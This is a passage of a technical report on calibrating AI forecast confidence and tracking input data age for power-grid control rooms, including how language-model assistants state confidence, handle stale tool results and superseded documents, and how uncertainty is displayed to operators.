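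Somers then calculated separate corrections for low, medium and high forecast winds. With these corrections, every forecaster's intervals contained 87% to 92% of outcomes when high wind was forecast, and the intervals became 2% to 4% narrower on average. Separate corrections are a good default for grid forecasts, provided each group has enough past cases. Gangwar and colleagues require at least 30 errors in a group and use one correction for all cases if a group has fewer. With exactly 30, the upper edge of their 90% interval depends on the largest error.

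Grouping did not help when the weather forecast was wrong. The forecast had been for medium wind in 16% of the periods when the wind was actually high, and coverage in those periods fell to about 55% whether or not Somers had corrected the intervals. In most high-wind misses, the farms produced more than the top of the interval, which is the dangerous direction for an operator watching a line that carries wind power out of a region. An audit that groups cases only by forecast wind would not reveal this failure, so developers should also group them by the wind that actually occurred.

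Somers studied small onshore farms and left out periods when turbines had been stopped or held below full output, which are most common in high winds. He measured the intervals but did not test whether they led to better decisions. Gangwar and colleagues report coverage close to target for forecasts of sunlight and wind speed one to twelve hours ahead in Phoenix, De Bilt, Cape Town and Seville. Their data come from a weather reconstruction, though, so the result does not cover turbine faults or output limits.

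### When the future stops resembling the past

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the past and future cases would make no difference to their probabilities. Data from power grids routinely violate this assumption. Forecast errors come in runs, because a badly forecast weather front causes errors for several hours in a row. Seasons change, companies connect new solar farms and data centres, and operators switch lines in and out.

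Suppose a developer uses a year of errors to set a 90% interval, and then new solar farms near the line double the typical error. The interval keeps its old width, so if the errors follow a bell curve, it now contains about 59% of outcomes while the screen still shows 90%. Nobody will find out until enough outcomes have come in, unless someone tells the developer about the solar farms. Old inputs can also make the interval too narrow, even if the grid hasn't changed.

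Adaptive conformal methods adjust the interval as outcomes arrive. One version that Somers tested aims for a 10% miss rate and sets the interval's width using a working miss rate. With a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, which keeps long-run coverage near 90% even if conditions drift.

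The adjustment can only respond to errors that have already happened. Even when Somers chose the best adaptive rule for each case with hindsight, the average gain over the ordinary correction at 30 minutes ahead was 3.5%, on a score that combines interval width and misses. At a day ahead, the adaptive rules did slightly worse than the ordinary correction, probably because their feedback arrived a day late. Adjusting aggressively, with a step size of 0.05, also widened the day-ahead quantile interval at Kelmarsh from 41% to 71% of the farm's capacity.

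An adaptive method can also maintain its coverage by producing intervals too wide to be useful. In tests on electricity demand in New South Wales, *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) found that one established method's intervals had an ordinary median width but an infinite average width, because some of them ruled nothing out. A developer therefore needs to report how wide the intervals get as well as how often they contain the outcome.

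### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Adaptive methods need outcomes, but an operator facing an unprecedented situation needs a warning before the outcome is known. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is meant to provide that warning. The simplest detector compares each value with its range in the training data. Demand in the Texas storm of 2021 would have triggered this detector for a model trained only on ordinary winters.

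Range checks miss unusual combinations of inputs. For example, an outdoor temperature of 35 °C and a demand of 40 GW may each be common in the training data but never have occurred together. A better detector measures how far the inputs as a set are from the nearest training cases, allowing for how much each input normally varies. Disagreement within an ensemble can be another warning, since models often diverge where they had little training data.

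Developers can also write down in advance the conditions in which a tool is meant to work. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard under which developers define an operational design domain, detect when the system has left it, and switch to a safe fallback. For a line-loading forecast, developers might specify a temperature range, a maximum number of lines out of service and a minimum number of working meters. Engineers can check such a list more easily than a distance computed by a model.

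All of these detectors miss some dangerous cases:

- The inputs may look ordinary while their relationship to the outcome has changed. If operators open a switch elsewhere and the model does not receive its position, the same demand and generation now produce a different flow on the line.
- Ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer, as in the example of the data centre.
- A frozen meter repeats a value that was normal when the instrument measured it, so it looks familiar by design.

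Making the detector more sensitive catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. A tool that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs will produce about three false warnings a day. Developers can measure this false-warning rate on past data, but the miss rate is much harder to measure because nobody has yet collected the inputs that matter.

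### Whether a recommended action is safe

A forecast can be accurate while the action based on it is dangerous. Suppose an AI tool correctly predicts that a line will reach 1,010 MW, 10 MW over its limit, and recommends rerouting power. The rerouting relieves that line but overloads another. An action can also be safe when the forecast is very uncertain, for example if cutting one power station's output would keep every line within its limit across the whole range of plausible forecasts for tomorrow's flow. A confidence figure beside a recommendation therefore needs a label showing whether it refers to the forecast or to the action.

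Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an assistant, proposed by Marot and colleagues, that sends an alarm in advance when its confidence in its actions is low, so that operators have time to get involved. Software can also test an action directly before anyone takes it by simulating the power flows. It starts from the estimated state of the grid, applies the proposed switching or change in output, and solves the physical equations for the power flow on each line. It then repeats the contingency analysis on the changed grid. An action fails the check if it overloads a line, either immediately or after one further failure.

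To estimate a probability, the software can repeat the calculation for many forecast scenarios. If an action keeps the grid within limits in 194 of 200 scenarios, it passes in 97%. That figure is reliable only if the scenarios are calibrated and capture how errors occur together. Ten separate 90% intervals don't make a 90% forecast for the whole grid, because if the errors were independent, all ten outcomes would fall inside their intervals only about 35% of the time.

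A simulation based on physical equations can still give wrong results if its inputs are wrong. In the earlier example, a broken link left a line's reading at 960 MW while its real flow rose to 1,030 MW. If the tool recommends a switching action that adds 30 MW to the line, the simulation predicts 990 MW and the action passes, but the real flow would be 1,060 MW. A similar error occurred in 2003, when MISO's software predicted no overload from a model that still included a failed line. Errors in line limits, switch positions and forecasts also affect the simulation's results. A standard power-flow calculation covers only the settled state after the action, so voltage swings or instability before the system settles need separate studies.

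An AI model can be well calibrated over all the actions it scores but overconfident about the one it recommends. Suppose it quickly estimates the safety of 5,000 actions and recommends the one with the highest score. Some scores will be too high by chance, and these will be overrepresented at the top of the list. Developers should therefore measure calibration on recommended actions only. They will have few real outcomes to work with, because when an operator rejects a recommendation, nobody sees what the action would have done.

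### Confidence from language-model assistants

The easiest way for developers to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. This is called stated confidence. The model generates the figure the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure needs checking like any other output.

A confidence figure can also come from the model's token probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues read the probabilities of the letters A to D for multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to add up to one. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". The method is hard to apply directly to longer text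 because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. Many companies that sell language models do not reveal these probabilities.

Developers can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Ten attempts take ten times as much computing, and all of them may contain the same mistake. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites calibration results for token probabilities and repeated answers, but these come from older models such as GPT-3. It also cites evidence that stated confidence can be more reliable than token probabilities after a model has been trained on human feedback. Steyvers and colleagues, however, cite evidence that asking a model for its confidence is less accurate. A developer would have to compare the methods on the model in use.

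Results from recent tests of stated confidence vary widely by task. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. For mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and above 0.4 for several other models.

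Stated confidence was much less accurate on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated confidence was 62% but it solved only 10%, an ECE of 0.51. Its confidence still ranked the problems well enough to help someone choose which to try first, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Unsolved mathematics is an extreme test, and letting the model pick its own problems may have selected those it was most overconfident about.

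Some models err in opposite directions on the same task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 17% of the time with an average confidence of 15%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to guess an author's age and found that stated confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 88% and was slightly higher when it was wrong. If a company changes the model behind its assistant, an "80%" on the screen may correspond to a different accuracy than before.

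Reading charts and searching documents resemble control-room work more closely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models 34 questions about charts and tables shown as images, each in three variants. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. In a separate test, hiding the relevant documents among irrelevant ones reduced Gemini's accuracy from 85% to 68%. Sánchez found that the automatic grading affected some of the document test's conclusions, so its exact figures are less certain.

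The most relevant test for operators uses sensor data. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models by giving them decades of raw satellite data and asking about changes on the ground. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each model answered every question three times. Of the 226 questions that the data could settle, Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20.

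The researchers then altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its values by up to 20%, while the ground stayed the same. The models could have detected every alteration by comparing that satellite's data with data from the others, but 53.5% of their previously right answers became wrong. Having redundant data did not ensure that the models used them to catch the fault, and a faulty meter among working ones poses a similar problem.

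None of these tests used an operator's questions about a grid. Their results support testing each assistant on the company's own tasks before displaying its stated confidence. When an assistant gets a forecast from other software, the safer design copies the forecast's tested interval to the screen unchanged, so that the language model cannot invent its own.

### What readers infer from an assistant's wording

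Most assistants show no confidence figure, and readers judge the answer by how it sounds. Steyvers and colleagues studied this with 301 people recruited online in the United States and not chosen for expertise. Participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities and with the correct answers.

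People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Their judgments were also a less reliable guide to which answers were right than the models' token probabilities. UC Irvine (2025) calls these the calibration gap and the discrimination gap in its announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the added length did not improve accuracy.

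A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and opened them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Readers' estimates rose with the confidence expressed. When the wording matched the model's token probability, both gaps narrowed. An assistant could apply this by choosing its opening phrase based on a measured probability and keeping the explanation short. The study used trivia and exam questions with models now several generations old, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. A trained operator can also check an answer against other screens, which the participants could not do.

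## Measuring how old the inputs are and what that does to the advice

To correct a confidence figure for old inputs, a company needs to know when the instrument took each reading and how much the measured quantity could have changed since.

### Four times for one reading

Suppose a meter measures 960 MW on the line at 14:00:00. The reading reaches the control centre at 14:00:03, the AI tool uses it in a calculation at 14:05:00, and the result appears on the screen at 14:05:10. An operator who looks at 14:09 sees data that are nine minutes old. If the screen shows only the time of the calculation, the data seem to be four minutes old.

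Cheng and Lin (2023), in *Modeling of SCADA and PMU Measurement Chains*, divide the delay before a state estimator uses a reading into two parts. Latency is the time the reading spends travelling, and buffer time is how long it then waits for the next run. If the tool in this example works the same way, its latency is three seconds and its buffer time nearly five minutes, so a faster link would barely reduce the delay. Cheng and Lin also describe time skew, the difference between measurement times within one set of readings. Skew can make the power entering and leaving a substation appear unbalanced even when every meter is accurate.

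Researchers who study communication networks call data age the age of information. In *Relation between Value and Age of Information in Feedback Control* (2024), each component has its own age, which depends on the freshest observation it has received. *Age of Information Optimization for Status Updates in Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) tracks age separately at a base station and a remote monitor. A new measurement resets the base station's age to zero, but sending that measurement to the monitor only sets the monitor's age to the base station's. Likewise, a control-room program that copies or processes a reading should pass on the original measurement time and never replace it with its own.

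The time of the original measurement isn't always available. Some field computers can time-stamp a change in a breaker's position, according to *How SCADA Acquires and Processes Data*, an undated guide to one vendor's control software, reposted on a personal website. Without a stamp from the field, the control centre has only the time it collected the reading. That is close enough if the field computer has just read the instrument, but not if the field computer lost its connection to the instrument an hour ago.

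### How often inputs refresh

| Input | Time between updates |
|---|---|
| Phasor measurements on a 60 Hz grid | 1/120 to 1/10 of a second |
| Breaker positions at ISO New England | 4 seconds |
| Power flows and other numerical readings at PJM | 10 seconds |
| State estimate at MISO in 2003 | 5 minutes |
| Battery and flexible-demand forecasts at ERCOT | 1 hour |
| US government weather models | 1 hour (regional) or 6 hours (global) |

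The figures for PJM and ISO New England come from *Dynamic Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in the Electrical Grid* (2020). The vendor's guide gives similar settings, in which SCADA collects the most important breaker positions every two seconds and less important measurements every ten.

Phasor measurement units use GPS clocks to record the size and timing of voltage and current waves. If a unit loses its GPS signal, its own clock drifts. In Cheng and Lin's example, a drift of 0.15 microseconds per second adds up to 90 microseconds after ten minutes. This error is too small to matter for data age, but it shifts the measured angle of the wave by 1.94 degrees.

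A good reading can be older than its refresh interval. With a ten-second interval and three seconds of latency, its age varies between 3 and 13 seconds, so an age limit of ten seconds would repeatedly flag good data. Weather forecasts have much longer delays because the models take time to run. If a new forecast arrives every six hours, with the six-hour delay that Somers assumed, the forecast in use is between 6 and 12 hours old, counting from its starting time.

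State estimators combine readings of different ages and can account for those differences. *Uncertainty Error Modeling for Non-Linear State Estimation With Unsynchronized SCADA and μPMU* (2022) simulated SCADA readings that arrived every one, two or four seconds at staggered times. Updating each reading's weight over time, instead of keeping it constant, reduced the accumulated estimation error by about 38% when the readings were moderately unsynchronized.

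### What quality flags tell a program

In the vendor's guide, an "old" flag means the last scan failed to retrieve a new value, so the screen still shows the last valid one. "Bad" marks unreliable data, for example from a faulty circuit, and "replaced" marks a value that an operator or the state estimator has substituted. The guide treats a value with no flag as reliable and accurate because the system retrieved it successfully in the last scan. This assumption fails when a meter freezes, because the field computer still responds to every scan on time and the reading carries no flag, even though the instrument stopped updating long ago.

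A combined flag can also lose useful detail. The guide's "suspect" flag covers old, bad, out-of-range and unchanging values alike. An AI tool that receives only this flag cannot distinguish a reading that was correct ten minutes ago from one that was never correct, although the old reading may still be usable with a wider margin of error. The tool can use a flag only if the company includes it in the tool's input, and NERC's rules do not require companies to do so.

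Range checks can produce old data. When a reading falls outside its plausible limits, the guide's software ignores it, keeps the previous value and flags that value as old. Suppose engineers set the upper limit for the line at 1,100 MW and a disturbance drives the real flow to 1,150 MW. The software would reject the correct reading, and an AI tool that ignores flags would keep using the last value within the limit when the line was in most danger.

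### Detecting stale data

Control software can flag a reading when no update has arrived within a set time. This time-out rule works well for a broken link. With a 30-second limit, the operator in the invented example would have had a warning at about 14:00:30. The rule misses a device that keeps sending an old value, and it raises false alarms for devices that report only changes. PJM's breaker positions update on change, so a breaker may send nothing either because it has stayed closed for a month or because its link has failed. A regular message confirming that the link still works would distinguish the two cases.

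A no-change rule detects readings that arrive on time and are marked good but never change. *Stale Data Detection*, from the same vendor's documentation, describes how engineers set a period and a minimum change for each reading. For example, the software could flag the line's meter if its value has not moved by more than 2 MW in ten minutes. That would catch a meter frozen at 960 MW since 14:00, but perhaps not until 14:10.

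This rule raises false alarms when a correct reading stays steady, as when a power station holds its output constant. Finding good settings takes trial and error, and bad ones can mark so many healthy readings as suspect that the rest of the control system becomes hard to use. In that case, the documentation suggests switching detection off for the whole system until staff have fixed the problem, but no frozen meters are detected while it is off. Equipment that is out of use normally reads zero, so the rule also ignores readings at or near zero and never flags a meter that fails at zero.

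Neither rule catches a steady delay. If a queue delivers every reading 20 minutes late, the readings still arrive regularly and vary normally. Only a time stamp from the field or a comparison with another source would reveal the delay.

A simple comparison can reveal bad data. If one reading shows a switch open and another shows current flowing through it, one of them must be wrong. NERC's *Loss of SE due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company whose state estimator failed when two sets of servers supplied contradictory data. NERC recommended a dashboard that shows the value from every source next to the estimator's value and highlights the differences. Comparing sources only works if they are independent, since two servers fed by the same frozen meter will show the same value.

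Faults often affect many readings at once. An entry in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a break that interrupted SCADA communications for eleven and a half hours. *Stale Data Detection* warns that a failed link to a neighbouring company could produce tens of thousands of stale-data alarms, and by default it allows individual alarms on at most 500 readings. It recommends counting the stale readings at each substation and raising one alarm when the count goes above zero.

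### Summarising the age of many inputs

Suppose the tool forecasts the line's loading from 50 inputs. At 14:20 their ages are as follows:

| Input | Data age | Allowed age |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the line | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 47 other meters | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Outdoor temperature | 25 minutes | 1 hour |
| Weather forecast | 7 hours | 12 hours |

The tool's output normally carries only the time of its last run, so all four ages disappear unless the developer keeps them.

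The age of the oldest input is easy to compute but useless here. The oldest input is the weather forecast, at seven hours, and the figure would be between six and twelve hours on any normal day. Only 1 in 50 inputs (2%) is past its limit, which sounds harmless, but the expired input is the one that matters most. The share of expired inputs is more useful when a whole substation stops reporting and many inputs expire together. ReliabilityFirst's *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper August 2021* (2023), a presentation from one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability, asks companies at what point they can no longer rely on their state estimator. A fixed percentage would be a poor answer, since ten stale meters spread across a well-instrumented area may do less harm than three at one poorly instrumented substation.

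The age of the most influential input, 20 minutes, reveals the real problem. Developers can measure influence by changing one input slightly and seeing how far the forecast moves. But an old reading of an influential input does little harm if the input has barely changed since, so it is better to multiply each input's influence by the amount it could have changed. If a change of one percentage point in the line's measured loading moves the forecast by 0.8 points, and the loading typically drifts by 4.5 points in 20 minutes, the old meter reading could put the forecast off by about 3.6 points. If one degree moves the forecast by 0.3 points and the temperature has probably changed by half a degree, the old temperature reading accounts for only 0.15 points. The tool can then name the meter as the input to check. Developers should keep the share of expired inputs as a second measure, because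 many small effects can add up.

Network researchers have looked for alternatives to plain age. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) lists several, including binary freshness, which records only whether information is fresh. The age of incorrect information combines freshness with correctness, growing only while the receiver's estimate is wrong. By this measure, a breaker position from last month still counts as fresh if the breaker has not moved since. The measure is useful for comparing designs in a simulation, where the true state is known, but a control room cannot compute it live without already knowing whether the reading is wrong.

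### How age changes the risk on the line

The allowed age of a reading depends on how fast the quantity changes and how close it is to a limit. To see this for the line, set aside the tool's 90% confidence and suppose that a fresh estimate puts the loading at 96% of the limit with a variance of 1 percentage point squared. Each minute without a new reading adds 1 to the variance. The loading is equally likely to drift up or down, and the errors follow a bell curve. After t minutes, the standard deviation is the square root of 1 + t, and the chance that the loading is above 100% is

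$$P(t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{100 - 96}{\sqrt{1 + t}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At three minutes, the standard deviation is 2 points, so the limit is two standard deviations away. At 15 minutes, it is 4 points and the limit is only one standard deviation away.

The table also shows what happens if the operator knows that demand is pushing the loading up or down by 0.2 points a minute.

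| Data age | No drift | Rising 0.2 points a minute | Falling 0.2 points a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 3 minutes | 2.3% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 15 minutes | 16% | 40% | 4% |

The screen would show 96% in all of these cases. If demand is rising at a known rate, the tool should raise the estimate, to 99% after 15 minutes, and also widen the uncertainty around it. In the invented example, the real flow reached 103% of the limit 20 minutes after the link failed. If demand had not been rising, the chance of a flow at least that high would have been about 6%, which is unusual but plausible.

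The margin matters as much as the age. At a loading of 90%, a 15-minute-old reading leaves only a 0.6% chance that the line is over its limit. The allowed age also depends on how fast the loading changes. To keep the chance below 1% at a loading of 96%, a company could use readings up to about two minutes old, or nearly 20 minutes old if the variance grew by only 0.1 a minute.

These figures depend on assumptions that a real line may not satisfy:

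- The variance may not grow forever. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey, notes that the estimation error levels off in a stable system but grows exponentially in an unstable one. If the variance on this line levelled off at 9, the chance of an overload would never exceed about 9%, however old the reading.
- Flows can jump when another line or a power station fails. This makes large changes more likely than the bell curve suggests.
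- The calculation gives the chance that the line is over its limit at that moment. The chance that it has been over at some point during the 15 minutes is about twice as high, at 32%.

Companies can estimate the growth in variance from their own records. Cheng and Lin calculate the error caused by a delay as the difference between the value when the reading is used and the value when the instrument took it. A company can apply this to a year of archived readings to find the typical change over 3 or 15 minutes, separately for conditions such as calm nights and evening ramps. A developer can also rerun the AI tool on archived data with its inputs delayed by different amounts, to find out how often advice given with 90% confidence is right at each input age.

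### Old advice, old models and old training data

Advice goes out of date even if its inputs were current when the tool ran. PJM's training course *lesson 3 telecomm and data exchange* teaches operators at generating companies that, while their data link to PJM has problems, the output targets they received earlier are stale and they should pass on dispatch instructions by voice. Events can also invalidate advice well before any time limit. If at 14:00 the tool recommends rerouting power and at 14:02 someone opens a breaker, the recommendation is based on a grid configuration that has since changed. The tool should therefore record which switch positions it assumed and recalculate when one of them changes.

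The grid model has its own age, best counted from when someone last checked it against the equipment in the field. In 2003, MISO's model still included lines that had failed. However, a recent update does not guarantee a correct model. In a 2023 case in NERC's guide, a company installed a scheduled quarterly update that contained a translation error, and the software that automatically adjusts power stations' output then sent them invalid targets. Companies therefore need to test each update as well as record its date.

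The age of training data matters less than what has changed since the data ended. Suppose a developer trained the line forecast on data from 2022 to 2025, and a large data centre opened nearby in March 2026. The forecast may be unreliable within weeks, while a similar model for a line with no new customers could remain accurate for years. The date of the last training run can also be misleading, because a model trained in September 2026 on the same data would still not account for the data centre. The operator's support staff need the end date of the training data and a list of the main changes since then.

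### Cached results in language-model assistants

Language-model assistants can add to the age of the data. To save time and money, the software around the model may cache tool results, storing them and reusing them when the same request is repeated. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that the answer to an encyclopedia query may stay valid for weeks, while a sensor reading may expire in seconds. A single expiry time for all results would therefore either waste calls or return outdated readings.

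*ChurnBench* (2026) compared a cache that refreshed each type of item on its own schedule with one that never refreshed. After one day, they gave identical results. Over 28 days, stale entries accumulated only in the cache that never refreshed. Contract terms with a 30-day expiry time did not go stale in either cache. Staleness depended on the time since each item's last refresh rather than the age of the cache.

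*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) measures the stale error rate, the share of answers from the cache whose source has changed since the answer was stored. For a control room, this measure would need to count only changes above a minimum size, because a line's flow is nearly always slightly different a few seconds later and a difference of 1 MW rarely matters.

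Even with the cache off, earlier results remain in the conversation. If an operator asks about the line at 14:00 and again at 14:20, the assistant may answer from the first result without calling SCADA again. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests a countermeasure that adds a notice to the next tool result when a file the model has already read changes.

### Superseded procedures

Many assistants answer questions by retrieving documents, and a company's archive may hold several versions of the same switching procedure. Search software usually ranks documents by similarity to the question, which doesn't show whether they are still in force. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives an example from computer security. When a system was asked whether a software flaw was still unpatched, its search found the notice announcing the flaw but ranked the note about the fix 420th among 2,300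 documents because the note used different words. The system answered that the flaw was unpatched. A search could miss a bulletin that withdraws a switching procedure for the same reason.

A language model can answer wrongly even when it has retrieved the current document, especially if it has also retrieved an outdated one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that had changed in Wikipedia. They gave language models dated passages, the current date and an instruction to prefer the newest information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B gave wrong or misleading answers 4% of the time. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, that rose to 14%. Putting the newest passage first helped Llama 3.1 70B but badly hurt the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

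Favouring recent documents in the search helped only partly. It reduced how often an outdated document appeared among the top five results from 88% of questions to 50%, but it also reduced how often a current document appeared, from 87% to 70%. This is a poor trade-off for a control room, where the right procedure may be one that has been valid for ten years.

Explicit version records avoid this trade-off. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for about 73,000 Chinese government and company documents. The system records which document replaced which, and filters out those no longer in force before the model writes an answer. On 200 questions it scored 97.7, against 88.1 for a hosted search service. The researchers were testing their company's own product, and the two systems also used different language models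 and search methods, so the version records may explain only part of the gap. An error in the records can also hide the correct document altogether. A utility has far fewer than 73,000 operating procedures, so its staff could check every replacement by hand.

### Whether language models notice elapsed time

A time stamp helps an assistant only if the model uses it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which a user returned after a gap and asked about something the model had already looked up with a tool. The model could answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. At least five people judged which was better in each case, and the researchers kept only the cases with a clear preference.

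Without time stamps, the models matched people's preferences little better than chance (50% on this measure). With time stamps, none exceeded 65%. The time stamps led most models to call tools more often, including when people thought it unnecessary, so the models did not get much better at telling old information from current. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and extra training on such cases greatly improved several small models. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

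Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, found a different failure in newer models. They gave five models records of an appointment, set the clock to 30 or 120 days after it, and had the user ask how to plan the evening. In 116 of 346 cases, a model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still answered as if the appointment were upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of the 116, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

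How the software presented the time made a large difference. When the models had to look up the date themselves, they treated the past appointment as upcoming in 71 of 118 cases. Putting the current date in the question reduced this to 28. In a similar comparison, stating that the appointment date had passed reduced the errors from 73 to 0 in 123 cases. The tasks were synthetic appointments in Chinese, with gaps of weeks or months, and other AI models graded most of the answers. Even so, the remedy is easy enough to adopt for control-room assistants. Ordinary software can subtract the two times, compare the result with the limit, and give the model a finished statement such as "this reading is 20 minutes old and its limit is one minute".

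A model given that statement can still make mistakes. When Su and colleagues told the models that the date had passed, 54% of the answers contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the records showed whether the user had attended. An assistant told that a flow reading has expired could similarly assert that the flow has risen, when the present flow is actually unknown.

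## Choosing how confidence and data age appear on the screen

A developer who knows how likely a forecast is to be right and how old its inputs are still has to fit both facts onto a screen that operators read at a glance. Suppose every meter is working and the tool forecasts that the line will carry 980 MW at six in the evening, 20 MW below its limit. If the tool's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 MW, the line has about an 80% chance of staying below the limit. The table gives seven ways to show this.

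| Format | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 80% chance of staying below 1,000 MW |
| Frequency | Stayed below 1,000 MW on 8 of 10 similar evenings |
| Category | Medium confidence |
| Interval band | Shading from 940 to 1,020 MW around the forecast |
| Dot plot | 20 dots along a scale of megawatts, 4 of them above the limit |
| Wording | "The line will probably stay below its limit" |
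| Past accuracy | When this tool gave 80% last year, it was right 78% of the time |

### Percentages, frequencies and categories

A percentage takes up little space, and staff can later compare it with outcomes. The display should show which event the percentage refers to, as the table does, because operators could mistake "80%" on its own for the line's loading.

Frequencies may be easier to act on. *Designing for Uncertainty in AI* (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a study by Cao and colleagues in which people screened for skin cancer with an AI system. Showing calibrated uncertainty did not help enough by itself, but showing how often the AI had been right helped people adjust how much they relied on it and made them less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed.

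"8 of 10 similar evenings" is hard to interpret unless operators know how similar the evenings were. Ten cases are also few, and 8 successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Searching for more cases brings in evenings that resemble today less. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for pulp mills that showed each forecast beside the five most similar situations in the mill's records. The five operators who tried it liked the comparison because they already search old records for similar situations when a process drifts, but they struggled to judge how similar the past cases were. A display for the line should therefore show the number of cases and what they have in common, such as temperature, demand and the lines out of service.

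Categories such as high, medium and low are the quickest to read, which is useful in a list of forty lines, but they discard information. If "medium" covers 60% to 85%, confidence that a line will not overload can fall from 84% to 62% without any change on the screen, although the chance of an overload has more than doubled, from 16% to 38%. A much smaller fall, from 86% to 84%, does change the label. Categories make most sense when each one corresponds to an action the operator should take and the exact percentage is available beside it.

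### Bands and dots

An interval band shows how far off the forecast could be, in the units operators work with. To interpret it, operators need to know what share of outcomes the band should contain, which graphs often omit. In this example, the 90% band runs from 940 to 1,020 MW and crosses the limit. A 50% band for the same forecast would run from 964 to 996 MW and look reassuring because it is entirely below the limit. Neither band shows the operator that the chance of an overload is 20%.

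The EXPLAIN project, a European collaboration on explainable AI for process plants that ran from 2022 to 2025, tested uncertainty bands with operators. One prototype, developed with the Swedish mining company Boliden, showed forecasts for flotation, a step that separates minerals from crushed ore. It combined an uncertainty band with sensor trends, similar past cases and a list of forecasting models. The project's guidebook to its results, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), reports that participants varied in how well they understood the band. Ljungberg and Kjellberg, who built on the project, make the stronger claim that operators had difficulty interpreting its uncertainty displays. The guidebook gives no count of these misunderstandings, but a band evidently needs explaining even to people who read trend graphs on every shift.

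The EXPLAIN prototype also drew past trends on top of current data, which could be confusing, according to the guidebook. A control-room operator could mistake a past curve for a current one, so past and current data need separate graphs or labels directly on the curves.

A short explanation can help operators understand the band. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs with and without a band. In the version with the band, an information button explained that the dark line was the most likely forecast and that a wider area meant more uncertainty. Participants did slightly worse on questions about the forecast values than on the other comprehension questions. An explanation for grid operators could add the sentence "Nine outcomes in ten should fall in the shaded area."

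Direct comparisons of graphical formats come mostly from other fields. Ljungberg and Kjellberg summarise one by Karagappa and colleagues, who tested five formats for public dashboards about epidemics: bands, overlapping bands, blur, small circular symbols and coloured markers. Coloured markers did worst, and ordinary bands had no significant advantage. In a follow-up with the other three formats, people performed best with the circular symbols. In about a third of the tasks that involved estimating uncertainty, the display did not give people enough information to do so accurately.

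In *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Explanations* (2023), a factory manager and a production manager looked at forecasts for a production process. They found a density plot (a curve that is highest at the most likely values) more accessible than a box plot, and said written explanations would prevent misreadings. These two managers' preferences are weak evidence of how quickly or accurately an operator would read either plot during a disturbance.

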